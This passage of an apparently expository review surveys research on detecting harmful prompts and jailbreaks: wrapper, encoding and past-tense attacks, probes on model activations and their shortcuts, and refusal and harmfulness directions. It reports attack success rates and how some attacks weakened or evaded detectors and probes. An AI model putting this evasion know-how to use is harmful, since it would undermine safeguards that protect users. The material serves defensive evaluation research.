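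Luo and colleagues ran the same prompts through several other detectors. The first two columns of numbers in the table come from applying the same arithmetic to the effects they reported. The detectors use their scales differently, so the direction of a change is more informative than its exact size.

| Detector | Wrapper's effect on harmless requests | Wrapper's effect on harmful requests | AUROC, plain | AUROC, wrapped |
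|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to inserted marker | +0.03 | −0.22 | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Attention without a marker | +0.20 | −0.14 | 0.945 | 0.751 |
| Attention to the system prompt | +0.27 | −0.09 | 0.956 | 0.828 |
| Tendency toward refusal words | −0.02 | −0.30 | 0.894 | 0.782 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +0.08 | +0.01 | 0.875 | 0.840 |

The detector that uses attention to the system prompt had a higher AUROC on wrapped prompts than the detector with the marker, but wrapping greatly increased its scores for harmless requests, so it would be more likely to give false alarms on unusual but harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 was the least accurate on plain requests but changed the least when Luo and colleagues added wrappers.

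### Harmful requests and successful attacks

Among the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the 27 that got a harmful answer from Llama tended to have lower scores with the marker than the 73 that did not (AUROC 0.220).

To test the score as a filter, Luo and colleagues set a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe prompts, and it flagged 5.7% of a separate sample. The filter blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway but only 4 of the 27 that succeeded (14.8%). That was still about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have stopped at the same false-alarm rate. The reversed ranking accounted for only about a quarter of the successful attacks that got through, and the filter would have missed about half of them even without a wrapper.

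A working detector of harm could still produce the reversed ranking. If Llama's refusals depend on a similar signal, it will tend to refuse requests where the signal is strong and answer those where it is weak. The filter then mostly repeats decisions the model has already made. The plain harmful requests showed the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.128, though only five of them succeeded. Luo and colleagues hypothesize instead that wrapping weakens the features the score uses and separately changes whatever governs compliance. The experiment doesn't rule out either explanation.

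The model's attention patterns did contain information about which attacks would succeed. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same measurements to predict attack success instead of harm. It reached an AUROC of 0.930, and 0.875 on wrappers left out of its training. So a developer who wants to predict which attacks will succeed should train and test on attack success.

The evidence about success is weaker than the evidence about harm. Three of the five wrappers produced only two successes each. Llama Guard 3 labeled the answers, and a second language model also labeled the answer harmful in only 14 of the 27 cases. The AUROC under the second model's labels was still 0.220. On a larger set of attacks, three automated judges had low agreement (a kappa of about 0.3), and no humans checked the labels. One judge marked about 30% of outright refusals as successful attacks, so Luo and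 colleagues excluded it from their conclusions.

The reversal was also weaker elsewhere. For Mistral, which had answered 68% of the harmful requests without a wrapper, the Llama score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.491. Across seven stronger attacks on Llama, including GCG and PAIR, the pooled AUROC was 0.313, but some individual attacks had AUROCs close to 0.5. How wrapping affects harm detection doesn't depend on these judgments of success, because the benchmark had already labeled the requests harmful or harmless.

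### Encoding one class or both

Luo and colleagues also show how easily a test of encoded prompts can give a false impression of good transfer to an unfamiliar format. They used Base64 and two ciphers that replace each letter with another. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the score separated these from unencoded harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89.

But character entropy, a statistic that does not depend on meaning, did even better. It measures how varied and evenly distributed a text's characters are. It separated the encoded harmful prompts from the plain harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.997. On the same prompts before encoding, its AUROC was 0.513, so it could not detect harm.

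When Luo and colleagues encoded the harmless prompts too, the original score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. The average was about the same on four other models. The first test had measured whether the score distinguished encoded text from ordinary text.

The entropy result also suggests that the encoding step added something besides the cipher. Replacing each letter with another doesn't change how evenly a text uses its characters, so its entropy should stay the same. Those two ciphers may have been recognizable by added text or greater length, since encoding made some prompts about five times as long.

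The model may have been unable to read much of the encoded text, so this failure is weak evidence about how the score handles ordinary text. But the experiment does show that a high detection rate on encoded attacks means little without a test on encoded harmless prompts.

### Requests in the past tense

A change of tense is a much smaller change of form. Someone who wants the bakery's recipe might ask how bakers used to make the house cake. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt drew a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

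| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

Allowing 20 attempts exaggerates the effect of tense, but GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests on the first attempt. Training R2D2 against GCG gave it almost no protection against an ordinary change of tense.

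The effect was strongest for subjects such as hacking and fraud and weaker for harassment and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests about harassment and sexual content contain more conspicuous words, which may be enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. The separate input filter that came with OpenAI's o1 models showed a similar weakness, blocking 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

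Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 2%, the attack success rate was 24% and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. The researchers didn't report results for harmless questions about the past, so the model may have learned to refuse alarming historical questions in general.

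Later models still had the weakness. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three leading models of late 2025 with 60 requests about harms relevant to West Africa, such as local fraud schemes. In English, switching from present to past tense cut the share of safe responses from 62% to 17% for GPT-5.1, from 40% to 15% for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 27% to 8% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three were at least slightly safer in the future tense than in the present, so they weren't failing on just any unusual tense.

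These experiments assume that changing the tense leaves the harm unchanged, which is only partly true. One of Said and Sani's requests is about cheating in a supervised exam, and its past-tense version asks how students did so five years ago, which a teacher might reasonably ask. This may also help explain why judges disagreed in 2024, when a Llama-3 judge counted 65% of the past-tense attacks on GPT-4o as successes and GPT-4 counted 88%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also noticed that many of o1's answers gave general information of limited use to an attacker. Some of the apparent defense failures may therefore be acceptable answers to a milder question, but this is unlikely to fully explain such large effects.

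### Artifacts from rewriting

Most matched prompts come from automatic rewriting, which can change more than the researchers intended. Luo and colleagues translated both harmful and safe prompts into several languages. Their score had an AUROC of 0.802 in Chinese and 0.778 in French but 0.228 in Japanese, meaning that safe Japanese prompts usually scored higher than harmful ones.

The Japanese translations were 2.4 times as similar to one another as the English originals, measured by shared three-character sequences. The translation program had apparently pushed different prompts toward the same style, so Luo and colleagues don't treat the result as clean evidence that the score fails in Japanese. But greater similarity alone should make the two classes harder to tell apart and move the AUROC toward 0.5, so it doesn't explain why the order reversed. Having people write the translations can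 avoid this kind of artifact, and Said and Sani employed native speakers to write the Hausa versions of their prompts. Two of their three models gave safe responses slightly more often in Hausa than in English, while GPT-5.1 gave them less often.

OR-Bench had a similar problem. When Cui and colleagues first asked a model to make harmful prompts harmless, it often moved them into fiction or added words such as "safe" and "legal". A detector could pass such a test by treating those words as signs of harmlessness. Cui and colleagues then told the model to avoid both, but some of the published examples still ask for "legitimate ways" to do something or for help "in a legal and authorized manner". Testing whether a simple word counter can separate the rewritten prompts from the originals would show how much of the problem remains.

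A wrapper also makes a prompt longer, which alone can change a detector's output. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, separated length from content in a test of prompt-injection detectors. ProtectAI-v2 gave an average attack score of 0.523 to harmlessly worded instructions to change a model's output when they stood alone, and 0.070 when they were inside a document, where they are real injections. Biswas then surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. The score was 0.007 with the document and 0.600 with the padding, so the document's content hid the attack, rather than its length. The equivalent control for a jailbreak wrapper is neutral text of the same length around the same request.

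## Probes trained to read harmfulness from a model's activations

Matched prompts show what a defense responds to, but the model may hold more information about harm than the defense uses. Researchers look for that information by training probes on the model's activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports probes for Llama-3.1-8B that reached an F1 score of 99% on WildJailbreak and about 83% on two other safety datasets. It concludes that safety-relevant information "already lives" in the model. The scores show that the activations contain something that correlates with the label "harmful", but identifying it takes further tests.

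### What a probe's accuracy shows

To train a probe, researchers collect prompts labeled harmful or harmless, run the model on each one and record its activations. They usually take them from one layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word), because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers per prompt. A linear probe has one weight for each number, plus a constant b, and calculates

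p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h is the weighted sum and p is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Suppose the activation had only two numbers, (2, −1), with weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until p matches the labels as closely as possible. The model itself doesn't change.

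Nothing in this procedure requires the probe to detect harm. If the bakery's harmful training prompts were all wrapped in stories and its harmless ones were all plain, a probe could fit the labels perfectly by detecting stories, as the story filter does.

A large probe raises a separate worry, which is that it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Since the tags follow no pattern, a probe has to memorize them word by word. The measure is

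selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network could memorize so well, its high tagging accuracy was weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points.

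The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on the same layer would have about 4,100. The larger probes' success therefore doesn't by itself support the researchers' further conclusion that harmful and harmless prompts are linearly separable.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. Its own method scored 74% on a control task, even though other tests suggested that the method itself learned little. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which penalizes a probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples.

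For harm probes, however, the main limitation of control tasks is that they can't detect a shortcut. They can show that a probe's information came from the model, but not whether that information is about harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property. This goes too far, because the bakery probe would also be highly selective, doing well on its real labels and badly on random ones, while still detecting stories.

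### Probes tested on unfamiliar datasets

Testing a probe on prompts from other sources can expose some of these shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained each probe on at most 500 prompts from one harmful dataset and at most 500 from one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets.

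They then kept Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless training data and tested the probes on three datasets not used to train any of them. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts the probe flagged as harmful. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, so every error on it is a false alarm. The table gives results in percent for the two Llama models.

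| Model | Harmful training data | Accuracy, familiar datasets | HarmBench, caught | AdvBench, caught | Dolly, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTails | 99.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

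The 8B probe trained on BeaverTails flagged harmful prompts two to three times as often as harmless ones, so it retained some useful signal. On the 70B model, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged harmless Dolly prompts about ten times as often as harmful ones. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a different threshold might have improved some of the probes' results. But a badly chosen threshold alone would not make a probe flag harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

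Grammar may have been one of the cues. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, so a probe that learned to tell questions from commands would miss nearly all of AdvBench. Grammar can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes flagged few of them.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same pairs of datasets. Their accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so a classifier could pass the original test without understanding the prompts. The probes may still have used something other than word counts, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy by different rules. Comparing them on data with misleading words is more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes for a different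 property, the capabilities that a request calls for. On 220 deliberately deceptive requests, the probes were right about this property 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the strongest text-based classifiers. So probes can capture more than surface wording.

The early layers provide better evidence that the harm probes relied on simple cues. A probe on the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the model has barely begun to combine words into meanings, was already 97.9% accurate on familiar data but caught only 23.3% of AdvBench. Probes on the model before instruction and safety training did about as well as those on the finished model, both on familiar data and on AdvBench, so safety training did not create the features the probes used.

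### Harmless prompts with the phrasing of harmful ones

In their most direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while preserving its grammar and length. A request to make a bomb, for example, became a request to make "a bread". A probe trained on the original AdvBench and Alpaca then classified these cleaned prompts. Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts so that they stayed harmless but lost AdvBench's phrasing.

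For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.5% on the original prompts, 20.6% on the cleaned ones and 96.0% on the paraphrases. How to interpret the 20.6% depends on which answer counts as correct for a cleaned prompt, and the paper is inconsistent about this. If the correct answer is "harmful", the probe flagged only 20.6% of the cleaned prompts, which would be a good result. If it is "harmless", the probe wrongly flagged the other 79.4%.

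A table caption says that the probes "maintain high accuracy on cleaned malicious content", although the accuracies in the table are low. The description of the experiment predicts that a probe that understood harm would do much worse on the cleaned prompts, which makes sense only if "harmful" is the correct answer for them. But the discussion of the paraphrases treats "benign" as correct, since it says that the probes mistook the cleaned prompts for malicious ones and correctly identified the paraphrases as benign. The numbers also fit "benign" much better. If "harmful" were the correct answer, the probe would have flagged only 21% of the harmless prompts that still sounded like AdvBench but 96% of the harmless paraphrases.

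On the second reading, the results fill three of the four cells needed to separate harm from phrasing:

| Phrasing | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As in AdvBench | about 99% | 79.4% |
| Paraphrased | not reported | 4.0% |

Removing the harm reduced the share of flagged prompts by about 20 percentage points, and changing the phrasing reduced it by another 75. The probe therefore responded mainly to phrasing, and perhaps somewhat to harm or harmful words. The comparison lacks paraphrased harmful requests, which matter because a probe that missed most of them would be nearly useless, while one that caught them would be using harm as well as phrasing.

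Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the effect of phrasing. First, the percentages are consistent with a test on all 500 cleaned prompts. If all 500 were used, most were near copies of prompts in the probe's training data, and a probe that had partly memorized those prompts would flag the copies too. Second, language models wrote the paraphrases and most of Alpaca's instructions, so the paraphrases may have looked harmless partly because they shared a machine-written style with the harmless training data.

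The pattern was similar on the other models and with HarmBench in place of AdvBench. Accuracy on cleaned prompts was between 20.6% and 36.5%, and paraphrasing raised it to between 82.7% and 100%. The type of probe didn't matter much either. On Gemma-3-4B, three types of classifier all scored between about 23% and 30% on cleaned prompts. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, so they probably relied on alarming words too.

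*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect from removing words. Deleting the words that best predicted the label lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means they ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones in more than 90% of pairs. The paper describes the probes as keyword counters, but losing the keywords alone would have lowered the AUROC only to about 0.5. The two groups were still easy to tell apart after the deletion, perhaps because it changed harmful and harmless prompts in different ways.

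### Holding out whole datasets

Wang and colleagues trained their probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset, so the probes' failures could reflect narrow training data. Fomin tested probes with much broader training in a study of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts.

Researchers normally evaluate such probes by cross-validation. They divide the prompts at random into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. Every dataset therefore contributes prompts to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which each round trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out.

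Probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. The chance of ranking a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes for three other models scored at least 0.998 under cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 on held-out datasets.

Results varied widely by dataset and model. At the standard threshold, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench when that dataset was left out, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

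The AdvBench result looks far better than the 41.7% that Wang and colleagues found on the same model, but the broader training probably helped less than this difference suggests. Fomin's training data still included HarmBench, which can substitute for AdvBench.

Fomin's label is "malicious", which covers much more than harmful content. More than two thirds of the malicious prompts are prompt injections or attempts to extract a secret password from a chatbot. A perfect detector of harmful requests would miss many of these, since revealing a made-up password harms nobody. Some of the drop on held-out datasets may come from training a single probe to recognize several different things.

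Dataset identity is a particularly strong shortcut in this collection. If someone randomly labeled nine of the 18 datasets "harmful", Fomin's classifier, which identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, could get at least that share of the labels right. This is, in effect, a control task for datasets, and it shows that high cross-validated accuracy is little evidence that a probe has learned harmfulness.

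Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. The table compares the two tests for Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracy in percent.

| Prompts tested | Only their dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2 | 90.5 |

Leaving out single datasets lowered the overall AUROC by 8.4 points, and leaving out whole categories lowered it by another 2.8. Most of the loss therefore occurs when the data come from a new source, even if the probe was trained on the same category of attack from other sources.

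The jailbreak row could mean that the probe can recognize jailbreaks without training on any. It could also mean that the category's only two datasets had so little in common that training on one didn't help with the other. Some of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks and probably stayed in the training data, so the category may not have been entirely new to the probe.

### The retention measure

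Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out which parts of a probe depend on particular datasets. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than the original activations. In this study, one feature responds to people asking the model to play a toxic character, and another responds to chemicals and explosives.

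Let w_j be the weight that a probe gives to feature j when it trains on every dataset, and let w_j^(−i) be the weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j),

the smallest fraction of the original weight that remains after leaving out any single dataset. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with three datasets in training, and weights of 1.8, 1.9 and 0.3 when each is left out in turn. The ratios are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.15, so the retention is 0.15. Nearly all of the feature's apparent connection with malicious prompts came from the third dataset. If the last weight had been 1.7 instead of 0.3, the retention would have been 0.85.

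Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is arbitrary, and on Llama the share ranged from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so simply comparing the two groups would have made them look like good features.

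Retention measures how much a feature depends on particular datasets, which isn't quite the same as whether it is irrelevant to harm. A feature for explosives would have low retention if only one dataset mentioned explosives, even though it would be a good sign of some harmful requests. Conversely, a feature for commanding language would have high retention if every malicious dataset used such language and the harmless ones didn't.

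The shortcuts also did not explain the drop on new datasets. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama probe, its average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop.

Another experiment suggests why the problem is hard to fix. Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the source dataset and removed them before training the probe. Accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The effects on individual datasets were far larger, including a gain of 21 points on one set of prompt injections and a loss of 34 on another. Removing only irrelevant information shouldn't have lowered accuracy, so the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information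 that identifies an attack. Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, didn't close the gap either.

### Whether the model encodes harm that the probe misses

A defender of probing could reply that these failures come from the training data. A probe learns whatever separates its examples, so it may learn a shortcut if the examples allow one, even when the model also represents harm. On this view, the experiments reveal flaws in the probes but provide no evidence about the model.

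Wang and colleagues largely agree. They asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models' accuracy ranged from 96.5% to 100% on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. Llama-3.1-8B classified 99.5% of HarmBench prompts as harmful, while the probe trained on its BeaverTails activations caught 29.0% of them. The model evidently had information that the probe didn't use.

It's less clear that this information was about harm. The direct questions used only the original prompts, and classifiers that just count words can tell AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly. A model that answered "unsafe" whenever a prompt contained an alarming word would also have done well. Wang and colleagues don't report asking the models about the cleaned prompts or XSTest's safe prompts.

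They also plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation and found that the harmful prompts and their cleaned versions overlapped. They take this as a sign that structure influences the model's representations more than meaning does. But a model can represent harm clearly in a direction that accounts for little of the variation, and such a plot would not show it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) provide better evidence for the reply in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They trained linear probes on an early and a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, then tested them on JailbreakBench, whose harmful and harmless prompts cover the same topics. As a control, they measured how well the same probes separated two collections of harmless prompts. The table gives the AUROC for each comparison.

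| Comparison | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts on the same topics | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two collections of harmless prompts | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at detecting harm. The middle-layer probe was better at detecting harm, and since the topics matched, it can't have relied on topic alone. The model's activations therefore seem to contain information closely related to harm that a suitable probe can read. But the middle-layer probe was also sensitive to the source of the prompts, since a probe unaffected by source would have scored 0.5 on the two harmless collections.

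Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to flag about 1% of one collection of harmless prompts. At that threshold, the probe flagged 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and caught 89 of the 100 plain harmful prompts. But when an attack searched for wrappers that would also get past the probe, the probe caught none of 300 attacked prompts. So a probe can detect something close to harm in ordinary prompts and still give no protection against an attacker who knows about the probe.

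If the training data are the problem, better data should help, and some evidence suggests they do. In a small pilot, *The Illusion of Intent* found that a probe trained on pairs of prompts with the same vocabulary but different intentions was much more robust to such pairs. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that probes for prompt injection generalized better as their training sets grew.

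Changing the model's task before reading its activations can also improve a probe. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message that told the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average AUROC on held-out datasets by 3.8 points. Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean instead had no benefit, but an instruction to classify the message as "A" or "B", with no explanation of either label, raised the AUROC by 3.6 points. The gain from the first instruction therefore doesn't show that it led the model to think about harm.

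David and Fomin conclude that the task of classifying makes the activations easier to read across datasets, whatever the labels mean. They explicitly don't claim that their probe reads harmfulness. The gains were similar on a Gemma model and small on a Qwen model whose probe already did very well. A probe can therefore improve on unseen datasets without any sign that it tracks the concept of harm more closely.

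The reply is therefore probably right about the models, but it doesn't help a defense that relies on a flawed probe. The defense acts only on the probe's output, so knowledge in the model that the probe misses does nothing to stop an attack.

### Probes that predict whether an attack will succeed

Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would work, rather than whether a request was harmful, using activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. HarmBench's automated judge labeled each attempt a success or a failure, and the training data contained equal numbers of each. On new prompts from attack methods used in training, accuracy was above 80% for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two.

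The transfer test used the ten most successful attack methods, leaving out one at a time. The probes often did worse than guessing on this test. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, on which every type of probe transferred better.

These results measure how well a probe predicts whether a jailbreak succeeds, which is different from detecting harm. If the same harmful request is put in two wrappers and only one works, one prompt is labeled "success" and the other "failure", even though the request is equally harmful in both. Since all 300 requests in the experiment were harmful, a perfect detector of harm would give every prompt the same answer and score 50% on the balanced data. To score well, a probe needs other information, such as whether the model will refuse or whether it can understand the wrapper. The difference between harm and jailbreak success also explains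 how Luo and colleagues' score could detect harm and still misrank the successful attacks.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model, even though the request is equally harmful whichever model receives it. The most successful attack worked more than 90% of the time on the Mistral model, but no attack worked more than 14% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B. A probe trained to predict success therefore has to learn the weaknesses of one particular model.

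A probe that has learned only which wrappers work could easily do worse than guessing on a new wrapper. Suppose the new wrapper works 90% of the time but resembles older wrappers that usually fail. The probe would predict failure almost every time. If the test sample isn't balanced between successes and failures, the probe would be right only about 10% of the time.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work in different ways, but they acknowledge that jailbreaks might share a feature their probes couldn't detect. Another of their experiments gives some reason to think such a feature exists. Using the probes to adjust the models' activations during an answer could make the models either more or less likely to comply with 100 harmful requests that had no wrapper. Although the probes couldn't reliably predict whether a new attack would succeed, they had apparently captured something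 that influences compliance beyond the attacks in their training data.

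## Experiments that intervene on harmfulness inside the model

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Suppose one number in the bakery chatbot's activations is high whenever a customer asks for the cake recipe. The chatbot may decline these requests because of that number or because of something else they have in common, and reading the number can't show which. If raising the number while a customer asks about opening hours makes the chatbot decline, the number affects its decisions.

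Interventions need controls too, because almost any large change can disrupt a model. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied small models that answered harmful requests once an attacker had supplied the opening words of the answer. Replacing the model's internal state at the start of the answer with its average state on harmful prompts restored refusal every time, but so did using its average state on harmless prompts. The replacement had only interrupted the answer, and the model then defaulted to refusing.

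### A direction from two averages

Most of these experiments use a difference of means. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations at one layer and one token, and average each set. The direction is

v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖,

where m₁ is the harmful average, m₀ is the harmless average, and the division gives v a length of 1. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 4) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, −3), its length is 5, and v is (0.8, −0.6).

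For a new prompt with activation h, the dot product h·v measures the strength of the signal. If v is (0.8, −0.6) and h is (3, 1), the strength is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Adding 2v to the activation, which researchers call steering, raises the strength to 3.8 and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to v unchanged.

The direction includes every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, so it can pick up the same shortcuts as a probe. Chua and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench and their harmless ones from ordinary chats, so the two sets differed in style as well as harm. Ball and colleagues reduced this problem by having ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words.

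### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Earlier research had found a direction that controls refusal, and many researchers assumed that it also represented harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole input, which comes slightly later because chat models receive a few formatting tokens after the user's text.

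Harmfulness and refusal normally go together, so the researchers also collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the accepted harmful instructions had activations close to those of other harmful instructions. At the end of the input, their activations were closer to those of harmless instructions that the model had accepted. The refused harmless instructions showed the opposite pattern. None of these instructions had a jailbreak wrapper, so wrappers can't explain the result.

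A direction computed at the first position was nearly unrelated to one computed at the second, with a cosine of about 0.1 on Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, however, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two did different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether an instruction could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the correct answer about a harmful instruction is now the agreeable one. Their presentation of the test gives two examples:

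| Instruction | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No (added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (reversed) | No (added) |

The harmfulness direction did not make "No" more likely for the cake, as it should have if it simply encouraged refusal. It also made models refuse ordinary harmless instructions, which it shouldn't have done if it encouraged agreement. A change in how the model assesses the instruction explains both effects.

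The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. "No" was already the right answer for the cake, so we learn little from seeing it unchanged. For the bomb, adding the refusal direction produced "No", which taken literally means that the instruction couldn't cause harm. Zhao and colleagues think the direction triggers words that express refusal, and they accepted in a public discussion of the work that this may be shallower than a decision to decline.

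The test also does not show whether the first direction represents harm or just an alarming subject, since a model that reacted to alarming subjects might also answer "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of harm, while refusal directions were more consistent. A defense that strengthens refusal could therefore transfer from one category to another without a general representation of harm.

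The harmfulness signal survived fine-tuning that trained models to accept harmful instructions. A detector that read the signal in Qwen2 was 75% accurate on harmful requests reworded with persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier.

### Whether jailbreaks weaken the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues concluded that some jailbreaks suppress refusal and leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Ball and colleagues found instead that successful jailbreaks usually weakened a signal of harm. They measured this signal at the end of the user's turn, in the middle layer of each of four models.

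More successful attacks did not always cause larger drops in the harm signal. Two of the largest drops came from wrappers that bury the request among unrelated writing tasks, but one of these wrappers succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen 14B, a role-play attack that succeeded 97% of the time caused a smaller drop. Ball and colleagues concluded that weakening the harm signal might not be the only way to jailbreak a model.

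Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, also found that successful attacks made harmful prompts look more like harmless ones. They projected activations at the last input token onto two dimensions and measured distances along the line between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one. On Llama-2-7B, the two averages were about 90 units apart. Plain AdvBench requests were 5.5 units from the harmful average, failed GCG prompts were 17.8 units away, and successful ones were 45.0.

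How far a prompt moves along this line doesn't determine whether it succeeds either. PAIR prompts that failed on the same model were 52.9 units from the harmful average, farther than the GCG prompts that succeeded. PAIR rewrites the whole request, which may make the request itself less harmful. The line also mixes harm with refusal, because the model should refuse the prompts at one end and answer those at the other.

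*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) seems to contradict these findings. Yin, Han and Li measured how much each attention head, a part of a layer that combines information from different tokens, contributed to the refusal direction. They used only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attack version. About 10,000 attack prompts yielded 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

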